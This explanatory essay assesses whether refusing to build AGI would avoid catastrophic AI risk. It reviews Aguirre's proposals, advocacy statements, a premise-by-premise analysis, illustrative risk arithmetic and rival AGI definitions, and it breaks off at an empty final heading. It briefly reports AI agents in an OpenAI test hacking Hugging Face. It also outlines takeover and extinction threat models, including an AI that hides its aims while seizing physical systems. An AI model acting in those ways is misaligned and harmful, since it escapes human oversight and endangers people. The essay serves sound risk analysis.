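# Would Not Building AGI Avoid Catastrophic AI Risk?

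## What the "don't build AGI" argument says and who makes it

The "don't build AGI" argument is that humanity can avoid the worst dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by not building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly all human cognitive tasks at expert level with little or no help. Its proponents think that nobody knows how to keep such a system under control, and that specialised AI and AI tools that people control can supply most of the benefits others hope to get from AGI.

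Supporters do not always make clear whether they think not building AGI would only lower the risk of a catastrophe from AI or remove it. The two claims differ on residual risk, which is any catastrophic or existential danger from AI that would remain in a world that never builds AGI.

### How AI systems are made and how they differ

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Most modern AI systems are instead neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Engineers find the weights through training, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes in *Keep the Future Human*. They choose a numerical score for how well the network does a task, check how small changes to the weights affect the score, move the weights in the direction that improves it most, and repeat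 this a huge number of times. In image recognition, the score rises as the network gives a higher probability to the correct label. The language models behind chatbots are first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and later rounds of training reward the answers that people prefer. Training the largest models of early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, that many would take around a billion years. Engineers do not design the weights piece by piece, and they cannot simply read them to find out what the system will do.

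A narrow AI is a system that engineers train for one task or family of tasks. A chess program, the usual example, may make moves that surprise every human player, but it can only play chess. A general-purpose AI handles many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, learned to generate text and also developed abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen. This category between narrow AI and AGI matters because a world without AGI could still contain general-purpose systems that fall just short of whatever counts as AGI.

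Experts disagree about whether even famous systems are narrow. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other jobs, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein.

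There is no agreed example of AGI. Aguirre illustrates it with a system that could run a company, or do any job that people do mainly by computer or phone, at least as well as people do. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, or human organisations, across nearly all cognitive tasks. As a minimum, Aguirre pictures a large group of AGIs, each more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating closely.

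The words "tool" and "agent" describe how much a system does on its own. Tool AI informs people or carries out bounded requests, while people make the important decisions. For example, a radiologist might use a program to mark suspicious patches on a scan. An agent chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming system, is an agent because it can edit files, run the software and try again when something breaks. How independently a system acts is separate from how broad its abilities are. A self-driving car is an agent with a narrow job, while a chatbot that only answers questions may cover every subject but take no action.

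### Catastrophe, extinction and the routes to them

In this debate, a catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be one example. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. A world government that nobody could ever remove or reform might qualify even if it killed no one.

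Harm also differs in how it comes about. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Criminals and government-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, a system might give a doctor bad advice or write faulty code that ends up in a power grid. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. The safety report's stricter definition also requires "no clear path to regaining control". In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, declared that AI companies "have already lost control of their products". By the stricter definition, that is true only if the companies had no clear way to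 regain it.

The "don't build AGI" argument is mainly about loss of control that ends in existential catastrophe. Misuse and accidents come up mostly as part of the risk that would remain without AGI.

### From a six-month pause to "close the gates"

Warnings about machines more capable than people go back to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The statistician I. J. Good later described how such machines could arise through an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that can improve its own design ends up far beyond human ability. Organised campaigning for restraint is much more recent. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The same year the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, issued a letter acknowledging that AI could cause human extinction. The group's *AI Safety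 Newsletter 65* traces the later campaigns to this letter.

Some supporters of the pause thought six months was far too short and wanted a shift towards powerful narrow AI. They argued that most machines people rely on do one job, and that specialised AI could likewise achieve a great deal, including cures for most diseases. They also argued that a protein-folding program does not need a model of the world that includes itself, so it has no basis for seeking power or resisting a shutdown. They admitted that a collection of narrow systems might cost more to build than one self-improving AGI and would achieve less. They also admitted that narrow AI could help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction, and that many narrow systems working together might come to behave like an AGI.

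Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, developed this argument into a full programme in March 2025. By AGI he means a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he expects it to do damage in several ways. A few giant companies could take over much of the economy, and with it much of the power of governments. Automation could disrupt work faster than society could adapt. The means to make new weapons could spread. A state that saw a rival nearing a decisive military advantage might act first to stop it. An AI that kept improving itself could become impossible to oversee. Aguirre thinks many of these risks would remain even if we solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably do what people want. That seems right for at least some of them, since an obedient AGI would still give great power to whoever commanded it.

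Aguirre is also sceptical that alignment will be solved in time. AI companies plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. He likens this to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Whether the company then does what the fern wants will depend on its executives and shareholders, and hardly at all on the instructions. The analogy assumes that each new system starts with interests of its own, as people do, which alignment researchers hope to prevent.

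His remedy is to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence with four measures:

- Developers would report the computation behind any model above 10^25 operations in training or 10^18 operations per second in use.
- Governments would cap that computation, at first at 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 per second.
- Developers of systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, which means that they answer for harm without anyone having to prove fault. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems could claim an exemption.
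- Regulators would license AI in tiers, with heavier proof of safety for more capable systems.

The caps are meant mainly to block superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless governments set it quite low, so stopping AGI depends on liability and licensing.

Tool AI would remain. On this view, there is no need for an AI physicist, because there are human physicists who would welcome better instruments. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so some very useful systems would fall far below any cap on computation. Aguirre grants that cures for diseases would come later without AGI and considers this a real drawback. But he argues that people can still build AGI later if they learn how to do it safely, whereas a disaster might be irreversible.

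Aguirre sees risks in tools too, comparing them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. On whether people could manage powerful tools, he says "a clear...maybe". Someone who wants a new chemical weapon must now find, pay and persuade a team of chemists, but a capable, loyal AI could replace that team. He also expects better scams, mass impersonation, large job losses over several years and a flood of content tailored to hook individual people. His hopeful verdict on managing tools covers only those about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Models have advanced a lot since then, so his verdict may not apply to current ones.

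### Sharpe and the question of inevitability

Two months after Aguirre, the blogger Nate Sharpe reached a similar position in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), at the end of a twelve-week course on AI safety. Sharpe defines AGI more specifically than most, as AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially all domains, works towards goals for more than a month at a time, runs at least five times faster than a person, is easy to copy and costs less than human labour.

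Sharpe mainly argues against the belief that AGI is inevitable. Governments have given up dangerous technologies before. They banned biological weapons in a 1975 convention, agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and in many countries outlawed human cloning. Sharpe acknowledges that these cases differ from AGI. A nuclear-armed satellite is fairly easy to detect, while a forbidden AI project may be very hard to find. Biological weapons, unlike AGI, offered no direct profit. The chips and data used for harmless AI could also be used for AGI. The precedents are enough to show that AGI isn't strictly inevitable, but they are much weaker evidence about whether restraint would last when building it could be worth trillions of dollars.

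In the post's opening summary, Sharpe urges a pause in "frontier AGI work", where "frontier" refers to the most capable systems of the day. Later, though, Sharpe judges a pause on all frontier development neither feasible nor quite warranted yet. Sharpe argues that any pause would do little unless nearly every country joined, and that one that achieved nothing would make the next harder to secure. Sharpe would rather build agreement now on which warning signs should trigger a pause, and meanwhile shift effort to tools and to defences against misuse.

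### The Statement on Superintelligence

The campaign's best-known text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" but does not mention AGI. The Institute launched this very short open letter on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The letter's website shows 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

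*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative media figure Steve Bannon. In the institute's own US poll, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The signatories differ over whether it should ever be built. Bengio discusses how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and Russell describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

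The demand has since spread to groups with no special interest in computing. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Its text, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the call for a prohibition and adds that developers must not design systems to copy themselves or resist shutdown. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but they did not promise to forgo AGI. Aguirre responded by calling for licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The Future of Life Institute helped produce most of these texts, and Sharpe borrows Aguirre's framework, so these sources are not all independent.

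They also want different things stopped. Aguirre would block full AGI and superintelligence, and would license the general-purpose systems that come close. Sharpe opposes AGI but would let frontier training continue until warning signs appear. Someone could sign the Statement and still favour an AGI that works at the level of a human expert. Definitions of superintelligence also vary slightly. On the Statement's website, it significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas in Hardin's announcement "most" tasks are enough. Aguirre defines full AGI as already superhuman, so his AGI is close to what others call superintelligence.

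Opponents of the argument fall into two main groups. Some hold that limited AI is dangerous enough. They can point out that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Others hold that AGI is not a meaningful category, so it is unclear what a ban would forbid. In George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived with the first large language models, while the AI researcher Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's machines.

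## The argument premise by premise

Even if AGI is too dangerous to build, it doesn't follow that a world without it would be safe from AI. That also depends on how dangerous everything else would be and on whether a decision not to build AGI would hold. To conclude that humanity can avoid existential catastrophe from AI by not building AGI, and can live safely with the AI it does build, an advocate needs something like these five premises:

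1. AI causes existential catastrophe only by way of AGI.
2. People can tell AGI apart from other AI well enough to leave it unbuilt.
3. What people build instead stays short of AGI, both singly and in combination.
4. People can govern the risks of what they build instead.
5. The refusal lasts.

Aguirre comes close to defending all five premises, though he does not set them out this way and never claims that tools are free of risk. Critics who think limited AI is dangerous enough reject premise 1 or 4, while those who think AGI is not a meaningful category reject premise 2.

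### What fails if a premise fails

If premise 1 is false, humanity could enforce a ban on AGI perfectly and still be destroyed by a less capable AI. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, avoids this problem by defining its ban differently. It describes four ways humanity might survive advanced AI. One is a "cultural plateau", a ban on any AI powerful enough to threaten human survival. By definition, that covers every system this dangerous, including one that is dangerous only because terrorists could use it. A ban on AGI would cover all these systems only if nothing short of AGI is that dangerous.

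Premise 1 is more plausible for loss of control than for misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes existential risk from accidents and misuse, such as help with making lethal pathogens, from the risk that AI systems adopt goals that conflict with human interests. Only the second typically assumes AGI or superintelligence. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* similarly argues that loss of control relies on AGI but many other serious risks do not. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' legal duty to regulate AI, also holds that disastrous outcomes do not require AGI.

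But "serious" and "disastrous" are weaker words than "existential". A weapon that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but it would not refute premise 1 if the survivors could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that a specialised system can be very dangerous if people deploy it widely or give it important decisions, but add that this does not show that moderately capable AI could cause an existential outcome. Showing that would also require explaining why the survivors could never rebuild.

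In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes work by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, who found that extinction in particular would be very hard for AI to bring about. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team could not rule out extinction through a combination of engineered pathogens, although the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They also could not rule out extinction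 through the secret production of a few hundred megatons of exceptionally powerful greenhouse gases.

In any of these scenarios, the AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. That sounds a lot like an AGI, which is some support for premise 1. However, people who wanted extinction could give the AI that objective, and perhaps some of its access to physical systems. Vermeer and his colleagues also considered only extinction, but a permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, allow that specific rather than general abilities might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of all the others.

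The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that killing everyone would be easy for an AI that was already in control. It could order part of the population to kill the rest, and it would have billions of years to finish. If that is right, the hard part is gaining control, and premise 1 depends largely on whether only an AGI could take control.

Premise 2 matters because developers cannot avoid building something they cannot identify. If the premise is false, a company could keep insisting that its latest system was not AGI until the system was already dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues expect the line to be fuzzy if governments ban AGI but allow current systems. They also consider banning machine learning, or even programming languages. Those lines might be clearer, but the losses would be enormous. Premise 2 does not require an exact boundary,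 because governments could draw the line well below anything that might be AGI and accept losing some safe and useful systems.

If premise 3 is false, the world could end up with AGI even though nobody set out to build it. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre concedes that pushing very hard on any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. It may be hard to make a very general and capable system that people cannot easily turn into an agent. He suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. He also recommends composite systems, in which no component is close to AGI but the whole is "both highly general and highly capable". By his own definition, only a lack of autonomy would separate such a composite from AGI. Premise 3 could also fail through patchwork AGI, in which general capability appears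 in a network of limited agents.

If premise 4 is false, a world without AGI could still suffer repeated AI catastrophes. If premise 5 is false, the ban only delays AGI. Delay would be valuable if people used the time to make AGI safer, but that is a weaker claim than the argument's conclusion.

How long the refusal must last depends on its purpose. Cappelen and colleagues look for a ban that could protect humanity for thousands of years. Aguirre wants one to last until people know how to build AGI safely, which could happen much sooner or never. Limits on computation may not stay effective that long by themselves. Aguirre cites research finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, a system that needed 10^27 operations to train, his proposed cap, would need only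 about 10^25 five years later.

### Five conclusions of different strength

Someone who thinks that humanity can avoid AI risk by not building AGI might have any of five conclusions in mind.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| No loss of control to an AGI | Premises 2, 3 and 5 |
| No loss of control to any AI | Premises 2, 3 and 5, and the further claim that only an AGI can escape human control |
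| No existential catastrophe from AI | Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| No catastrophe of any kind from AI | Premises 2, 3 and 5, and premise 4 without a single serious failure |
| Lower total risk from AI | No premise in full, but the ban must reduce the risk from AGI by more than it increases other risks |

The conclusion about AGI is nearly true by definition, because nobody can lose control to an AGI that doesn't exist. The only question is whether the world stays free of AGI, and premises 2, 3 and 5 are meant to show that it does.

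Premise 1 alone does not rule out loss of control to other AI. Suppose a fairly simple program copied itself across the internet and did a lot of damage, and nobody could remove it for ten years. People would have lost control of it, but humanity would recover. Existential catastrophe can also happen without loss of control, for example if a government used obedient AI to make its rule permanent.

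The row on existential catastrophe omits premise 4 because, if premise 1 is true, badly governed tools might kill millions of people but could not permanently end humanity's prospects. Advocates still have good reason to care about governing tools, because millions of deaths matter and because premise 1 may be false. If it is false, they need governance to prevent every existential catastrophe that lesser AI could cause.

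Not building AGI could lower total risk even if some developers evade the ban and some tools cause terrible harm. Preventing every catastrophe is much harder, because people would have to govern the risks of tools successfully every time, and a single engineered pandemic would count as a failure.

### Aguirre's case that people can govern tools

In the summary of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes the dangers of tool AI as "risks we can govern, like those of other powerful technologies", and contrasts them with existential threats to human agency and civilisation. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to show the difference. A chainsaw is dangerous, but it has no aims of its own, so training and safety guards deal with much of the danger, whereas a tiger may attack an owner who has done everything right.

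The comparison gives a reason to think that tools and AGI are dangerous in different ways. It is much weaker evidence that tools pose little danger, because a chainsaw cannot help one person kill thousands, as an AI tool might. Aguirre himself writes in the chapter on tools that being a tool does not make a system inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe. He thinks systems with two of the three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence carry a higher risk and will take major efforts to manage.

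Aguirre also sets a demanding standard for control. People must be closely involved in what a system does and must not hand over the key decisions. If a system does act by itself, its developers should provide a guarantee, meaning a number for how likely it is to fail and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. The best guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. When Aguirre wrote this in 2025, engineers could prove only simple properties of quite short programs, and he called the plan to extend the method to AI "very ambitious".

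He proposes different remedies for different dangers:

- To stop AI from standing in for a team of weapons chemists, he thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough, as long as developers manage every such system and access to it responsibly. If a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove the safeguards. He therefore wants strong limits on public release, similar to those on the details of nuclear technology.
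- Against mass impersonation, he wants laws that make developers liable, watermarks on AI content, and ways to trace a picture or a claim back to its origin.
- For people who lose their jobs, he suggests a universal basic income or a share of assets, together with a cultural shift towards valuing human work.
- Against personalised manipulation, he suggests privacy rules and AI assistants with a legal duty to their users. He admits that society's failure to control social media "does not bode well".

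Most of these remedies did not exist on any large scale when he proposed them. His answer to whether people can manage such powerful tools is "maybe". He writes that they are "probably manageable" if there is the will and coordination to do it, but that "we could also fail in doing it". In a footnote he predicts that any AI capability people develop will probably spread in the long run, and says that robust defences against the resulting risks do not yet exist.

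The essay's summary is more confident than the chapter that supports it. The chapter makes a reasonable case that people could govern tools if governments acted, developers restricted access and capabilities did not advance too far, but it does not show that these things will happen. Aguirre was still asking for many of the same measures in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), where he called for liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

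Aguirre's comparative argument seems stronger. If people may struggle to manage today's tools, he finds it hard to see how more powerful systems would help, unless people put those systems in charge and hoped for the best. One could reply that AGI might invent better defences, such as faster vaccines, but Aguirre thinks people with good AI tools could build such defences too. If he is right, not building AGI could lower the total risk even if nobody ever makes the tools safe.

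### A worked example with invented numbers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI brings several credible catastrophic risks, such as takeover by a misaligned AGI, misuse and preventive war. They use "catastrophic" for events at least as bad as 100 million deaths. Because the risks rest on different assumptions, rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others, and together they make a catastrophe more likely. A ban on AGI would remove some of these risks but not others. The arithmetic below helps show how much that matters, using invented numbers that are not estimates of the real risks.

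Suppose that without a ban, AGI arrives with probability 0.8 and, if it arrives, causes a catastrophe with probability 0.10. The risk from AGI is then 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. Suppose other AI causes a catastrophe with probability 0.02, independently of AGI. Humanity must escape both dangers to avoid catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 − (0.92 × 0.98), or about 0.098.

A perfect ban removes the risk from AGI and leaves a 2 per cent risk from other sources. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody builds AGI despite the ban. The risk from AGI is then 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

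| Scenario | Risk from AGI | Risk from other AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 8% | 2% | 9.8% |
| Perfect ban | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Ban that fails 30% of the time | 3% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Same leaky ban, other AI risk doubles | 3% | 4% | 6.9% |
| Same leaky ban, other AI risk reaches about 7% | 3% | 7% | 9.8% |

Other AI might become more dangerous under a ban. Aguirre expects companies to shift resources towards making smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised, and some of those systems could be useful for making weapons. In this example, the leaky ban stops helping once the risk from other AI passes about 7 per cent.

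On these numbers, a ban can be well worth having even though it doesn't fully prevent AGI and doubles the risk from other AI. But the result depends heavily on how dangerous AGI is. If AGI had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 2.8 per cent without a ban and 4.3 per cent with the same ban. People who disagree about the ban may therefore agree about how other AI would develop and disagree mainly about how dangerous AGI is.

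The example treats all catastrophes as equally bad, which hides the strongest part of the case for a ban. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that humanity never recovers from it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of AGI catastrophes are existential but only one in a hundred of the others are. Existential risk is then about 4 per cent without a ban and 0.02 per cent with a perfect one. The ban removes more than 99 per cent of the existential risk, compared with about four-fifths of the catastrophic risk. The example also omits a possibility that Sienicki and Sienicki point out, that people could lose their influence over the future gradually, without a sudden catastrophe.

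The risks are also unlikely to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition can weaken safeguards and that misuse can involve autonomous systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that some risks may be inversely related. If we learned that a misaligned AGI was unlikely to take over, for instance, we might have to raise our estimate of the chance that people would misuse an obedient one. With risks as small as 8 and 2 per cent, this makes little difference to the combined risk, which must lie between 8 and 10 per cent however the two are related.

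A more serious problem is that a ban could change how dangerous AGI is when it does arrive. Cappelen and colleagues compare the ways of surviving AI to layers of Swiss cheese, which let a catastrophe through only if their holes line up. A secret project that breaks the ban may also be careless about safety. If the risk from other AI is still 2 per cent and an AGI built openly has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the leaky ban stops helping once an AGI built in defiance of it has about a 27 per cent chance of causing one. But a ban that held for decades before failing might give researchers time to make AGI safer.

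The example also doesn't specify a time period. A ban with a 30 per cent chance of failing over 50 years has about a 0.7 per cent chance of failing each year, which sounds quite reliable. At that rate, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of lasting a thousand years.

Finally, the totals include only harm from AI. Vermeer opposes shutting AI down because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Banning only AGI would give up much less than shutting down all AI, but it would still have drawbacks, such as delayed cures, as Aguirre concedes.

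## Whether the line between AGI and other AI can be drawn

Premise 2 is that people can tell AGI apart from other AI well enough to avoid building it. One way to test this is to apply several published definitions of AGI to the same systems. The definitions give the same result for chess programs, but often give different results for the general-purpose systems that a ban would most need to classify.

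### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre dislikes the usual description of AGI as "human-level AI" because there is no single human level. People differ enormously in how well they do a given task, and an AI may be far better than everyone at arithmetic and worse than most people at something else. His own definition combines autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can take on) and intelligence (how well it does them). In early 2025 he thought only humans were high in all three.

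Many systems have one or two of the properties. AlphaFold is extremely good at its job, but the job is narrow and a person has to supply each protein. Programs that beat everyone at Go or poker choose their own moves, so they have intelligence and a limited kind of autonomy without generality. The chatbots of 2024 were general and fairly capable, but they mostly relied on their users to act. Aguirre thinks this was largely because they made too many mistakes. A system that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step job correctly only about half the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it would succeed about nine times in ten, so a modest gain in reliability can make a system much more useful as an agent.

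His essay sorts AI into grades. Leaving out tool AI, which he treats separately, they are:

| Grade | What it can do | Examples given in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or family of tasks | Chess programs, AlphaFold, Siri |
| General-purpose AI | Various tasks, including some it was not trained for | GPT-4, Claude |
| Human-competitive AI, or "weak" AGI | Tasks at an average human level, sometimes better | OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 |
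| Expert-competitive AI, or "partial" AGI | Most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
| Full AGI | Roughly all intellectual tasks at or above expert level, without help | None |
| Superintelligence | Far more than all human experts combined | None |

Aguirre admits that full AGI is a very high bar, and no human could meet it. He suggests imagining the ten most capable people you know of combined into one person who never tires and works for less than the minimum wage. But three of the grades have "AGI" in their names, so by his own table people in 2025 could truthfully say either that AGI existed or that it did not. According to a note under the table, the grades are points on "continuous spectra rather than sharp divisions".

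### Google DeepMind's levels

An older scheme from Google DeepMind, described by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Position*, rates each system by how well it performs and how general it is, and treats its autonomy separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the performance levels. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

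Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces some of the original examples, including the spelling checker Grammarly as Expert Narrow AI and the chess computer Deep Blue as Virtuoso Narrow AI. The first version of ChatGPT was rated only Emerging AGI. The paper also adds a category between narrow and general for systems that are expert at some skills and passable at the rest. This category fits many language models fairly well, which suggests that two categories were not enough.

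On this scheme, Competent AGI is the level that best fits most people's idea of AGI. Its bar is much lower than Aguirre's. A Competent AGI would need to do about as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, while Aguirre's full AGI would need to match the best of a hundred skilled adults on essentially all of them.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to make the idea measurable. They define an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Their test uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over decades by studying which test results correlate. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

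| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into smaller ones. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The points for storing memories depend on whether a system keeps what it learns from experience. One test asks it to summarise the ending of a novel that the user showed it the day before. Neither model scored any points for storing memories. Physical skills such as catching a ball do not count.

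People grade the systems by hand, using whatever tests are best at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that others might weight the abilities differently. They also warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90 but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and might be much less useful than people would expect from its score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that adding up the scores lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. If you instead multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, which is another common kind of average, GPT-5 gets zero. The choice of average therefore greatly affects how close to AGI a system appears to be, though not whether it is an AGI, because a perfect score requires full marks in everything under either method.

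A perfect score is also harder to get than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of every ability on the list. Many university graduates would presumably fall short.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved so much since GPT-5 that these scores are a poor guide to whether the systems of late 2026 would qualify as AGI.

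### Five hard cases

The table below applies the three definitions to five kinds of system. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, except where a source classifies the system directly.

| System | Aguirre | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow AI | Virtuoso or Superhuman Narrow AI | About 0 out of 100 |
| Protein model | Narrow AI | Superhuman Narrow AI | About 0 out of 100 |
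| Language model that only answers questions | Not full AGI, however good the answers | AGI if it is good enough at most tasks | Not AGI if it lacks memory, vision or hearing |
| The same model with a computer and a week to work | Possibly full AGI | AGI if it is good enough at most tasks | Probably little change |
| Model that is superhuman at mathematics but weak at seeing | Not full AGI | Possibly AGI | Not AGI |

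The chess engine and the protein model are clearly not AGI. A chess engine could not read the questions on a test of general knowledge. Experts may disagree about whether AlphaFold 3 is narrow or general-purpose, but it is not an AGI under any definition here.

The language model that only answers questions is harder to classify. Under Aguirre's definition it cannot be a full AGI, because it does nothing by itself, even if it could give better advice than any human expert on every subject, including how to build weapons. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, so a lack of it would not by itself rule the model out. On the 100-point test, a model that handles only text and forgets every conversation could score at most about 62, because 38 points are for vision, hearing, long-term storage and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound.

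Suppose a customer connects the same model to a computer, gives it a goal and leaves it alone for a week. Its weights have not changed, but it is much more autonomous, and on Aguirre's definition it may have become an AGI. If so, the customer built the AGI, not the company that trained the model. This is a problem for a ban on building AGI, because the last step may be cheap and happen outside any laboratory.

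One way around the difficulty is to judge a system by what it could do. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists this among the principles behind Google DeepMind's levels. Showing that a system can perform the tasks is enough, even if nobody has put it to use, so a developer could not avoid the label by keeping a model in the laboratory. But the principle does not settle whether the computer is part of the system. If it is, testers would have to guess which tools people might later add.

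Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such additions, and describe long inputs and web searches as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A model that kept notes in files might finish a week's work and still earn few or no points for long-term memory. That is a reasonable way to measure how closely a machine resembles a human mind, but it is less reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm, because a system that relies on notes instead of memory could still hack into computers.

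The last case is close to that of GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and 4 out of 10 for vision. Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged". The 100-point test gives no extra credit for superhuman ability, so a system that could prove theorems no mathematician can would get the same 10 points for mathematics as a very good student. With 4 for vision and full marks for everything else, it would score 94 and would not be an AGI. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, which requires competence only at most tasks, poor vision might not disqualify it.

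### Whether AGI has already arrived

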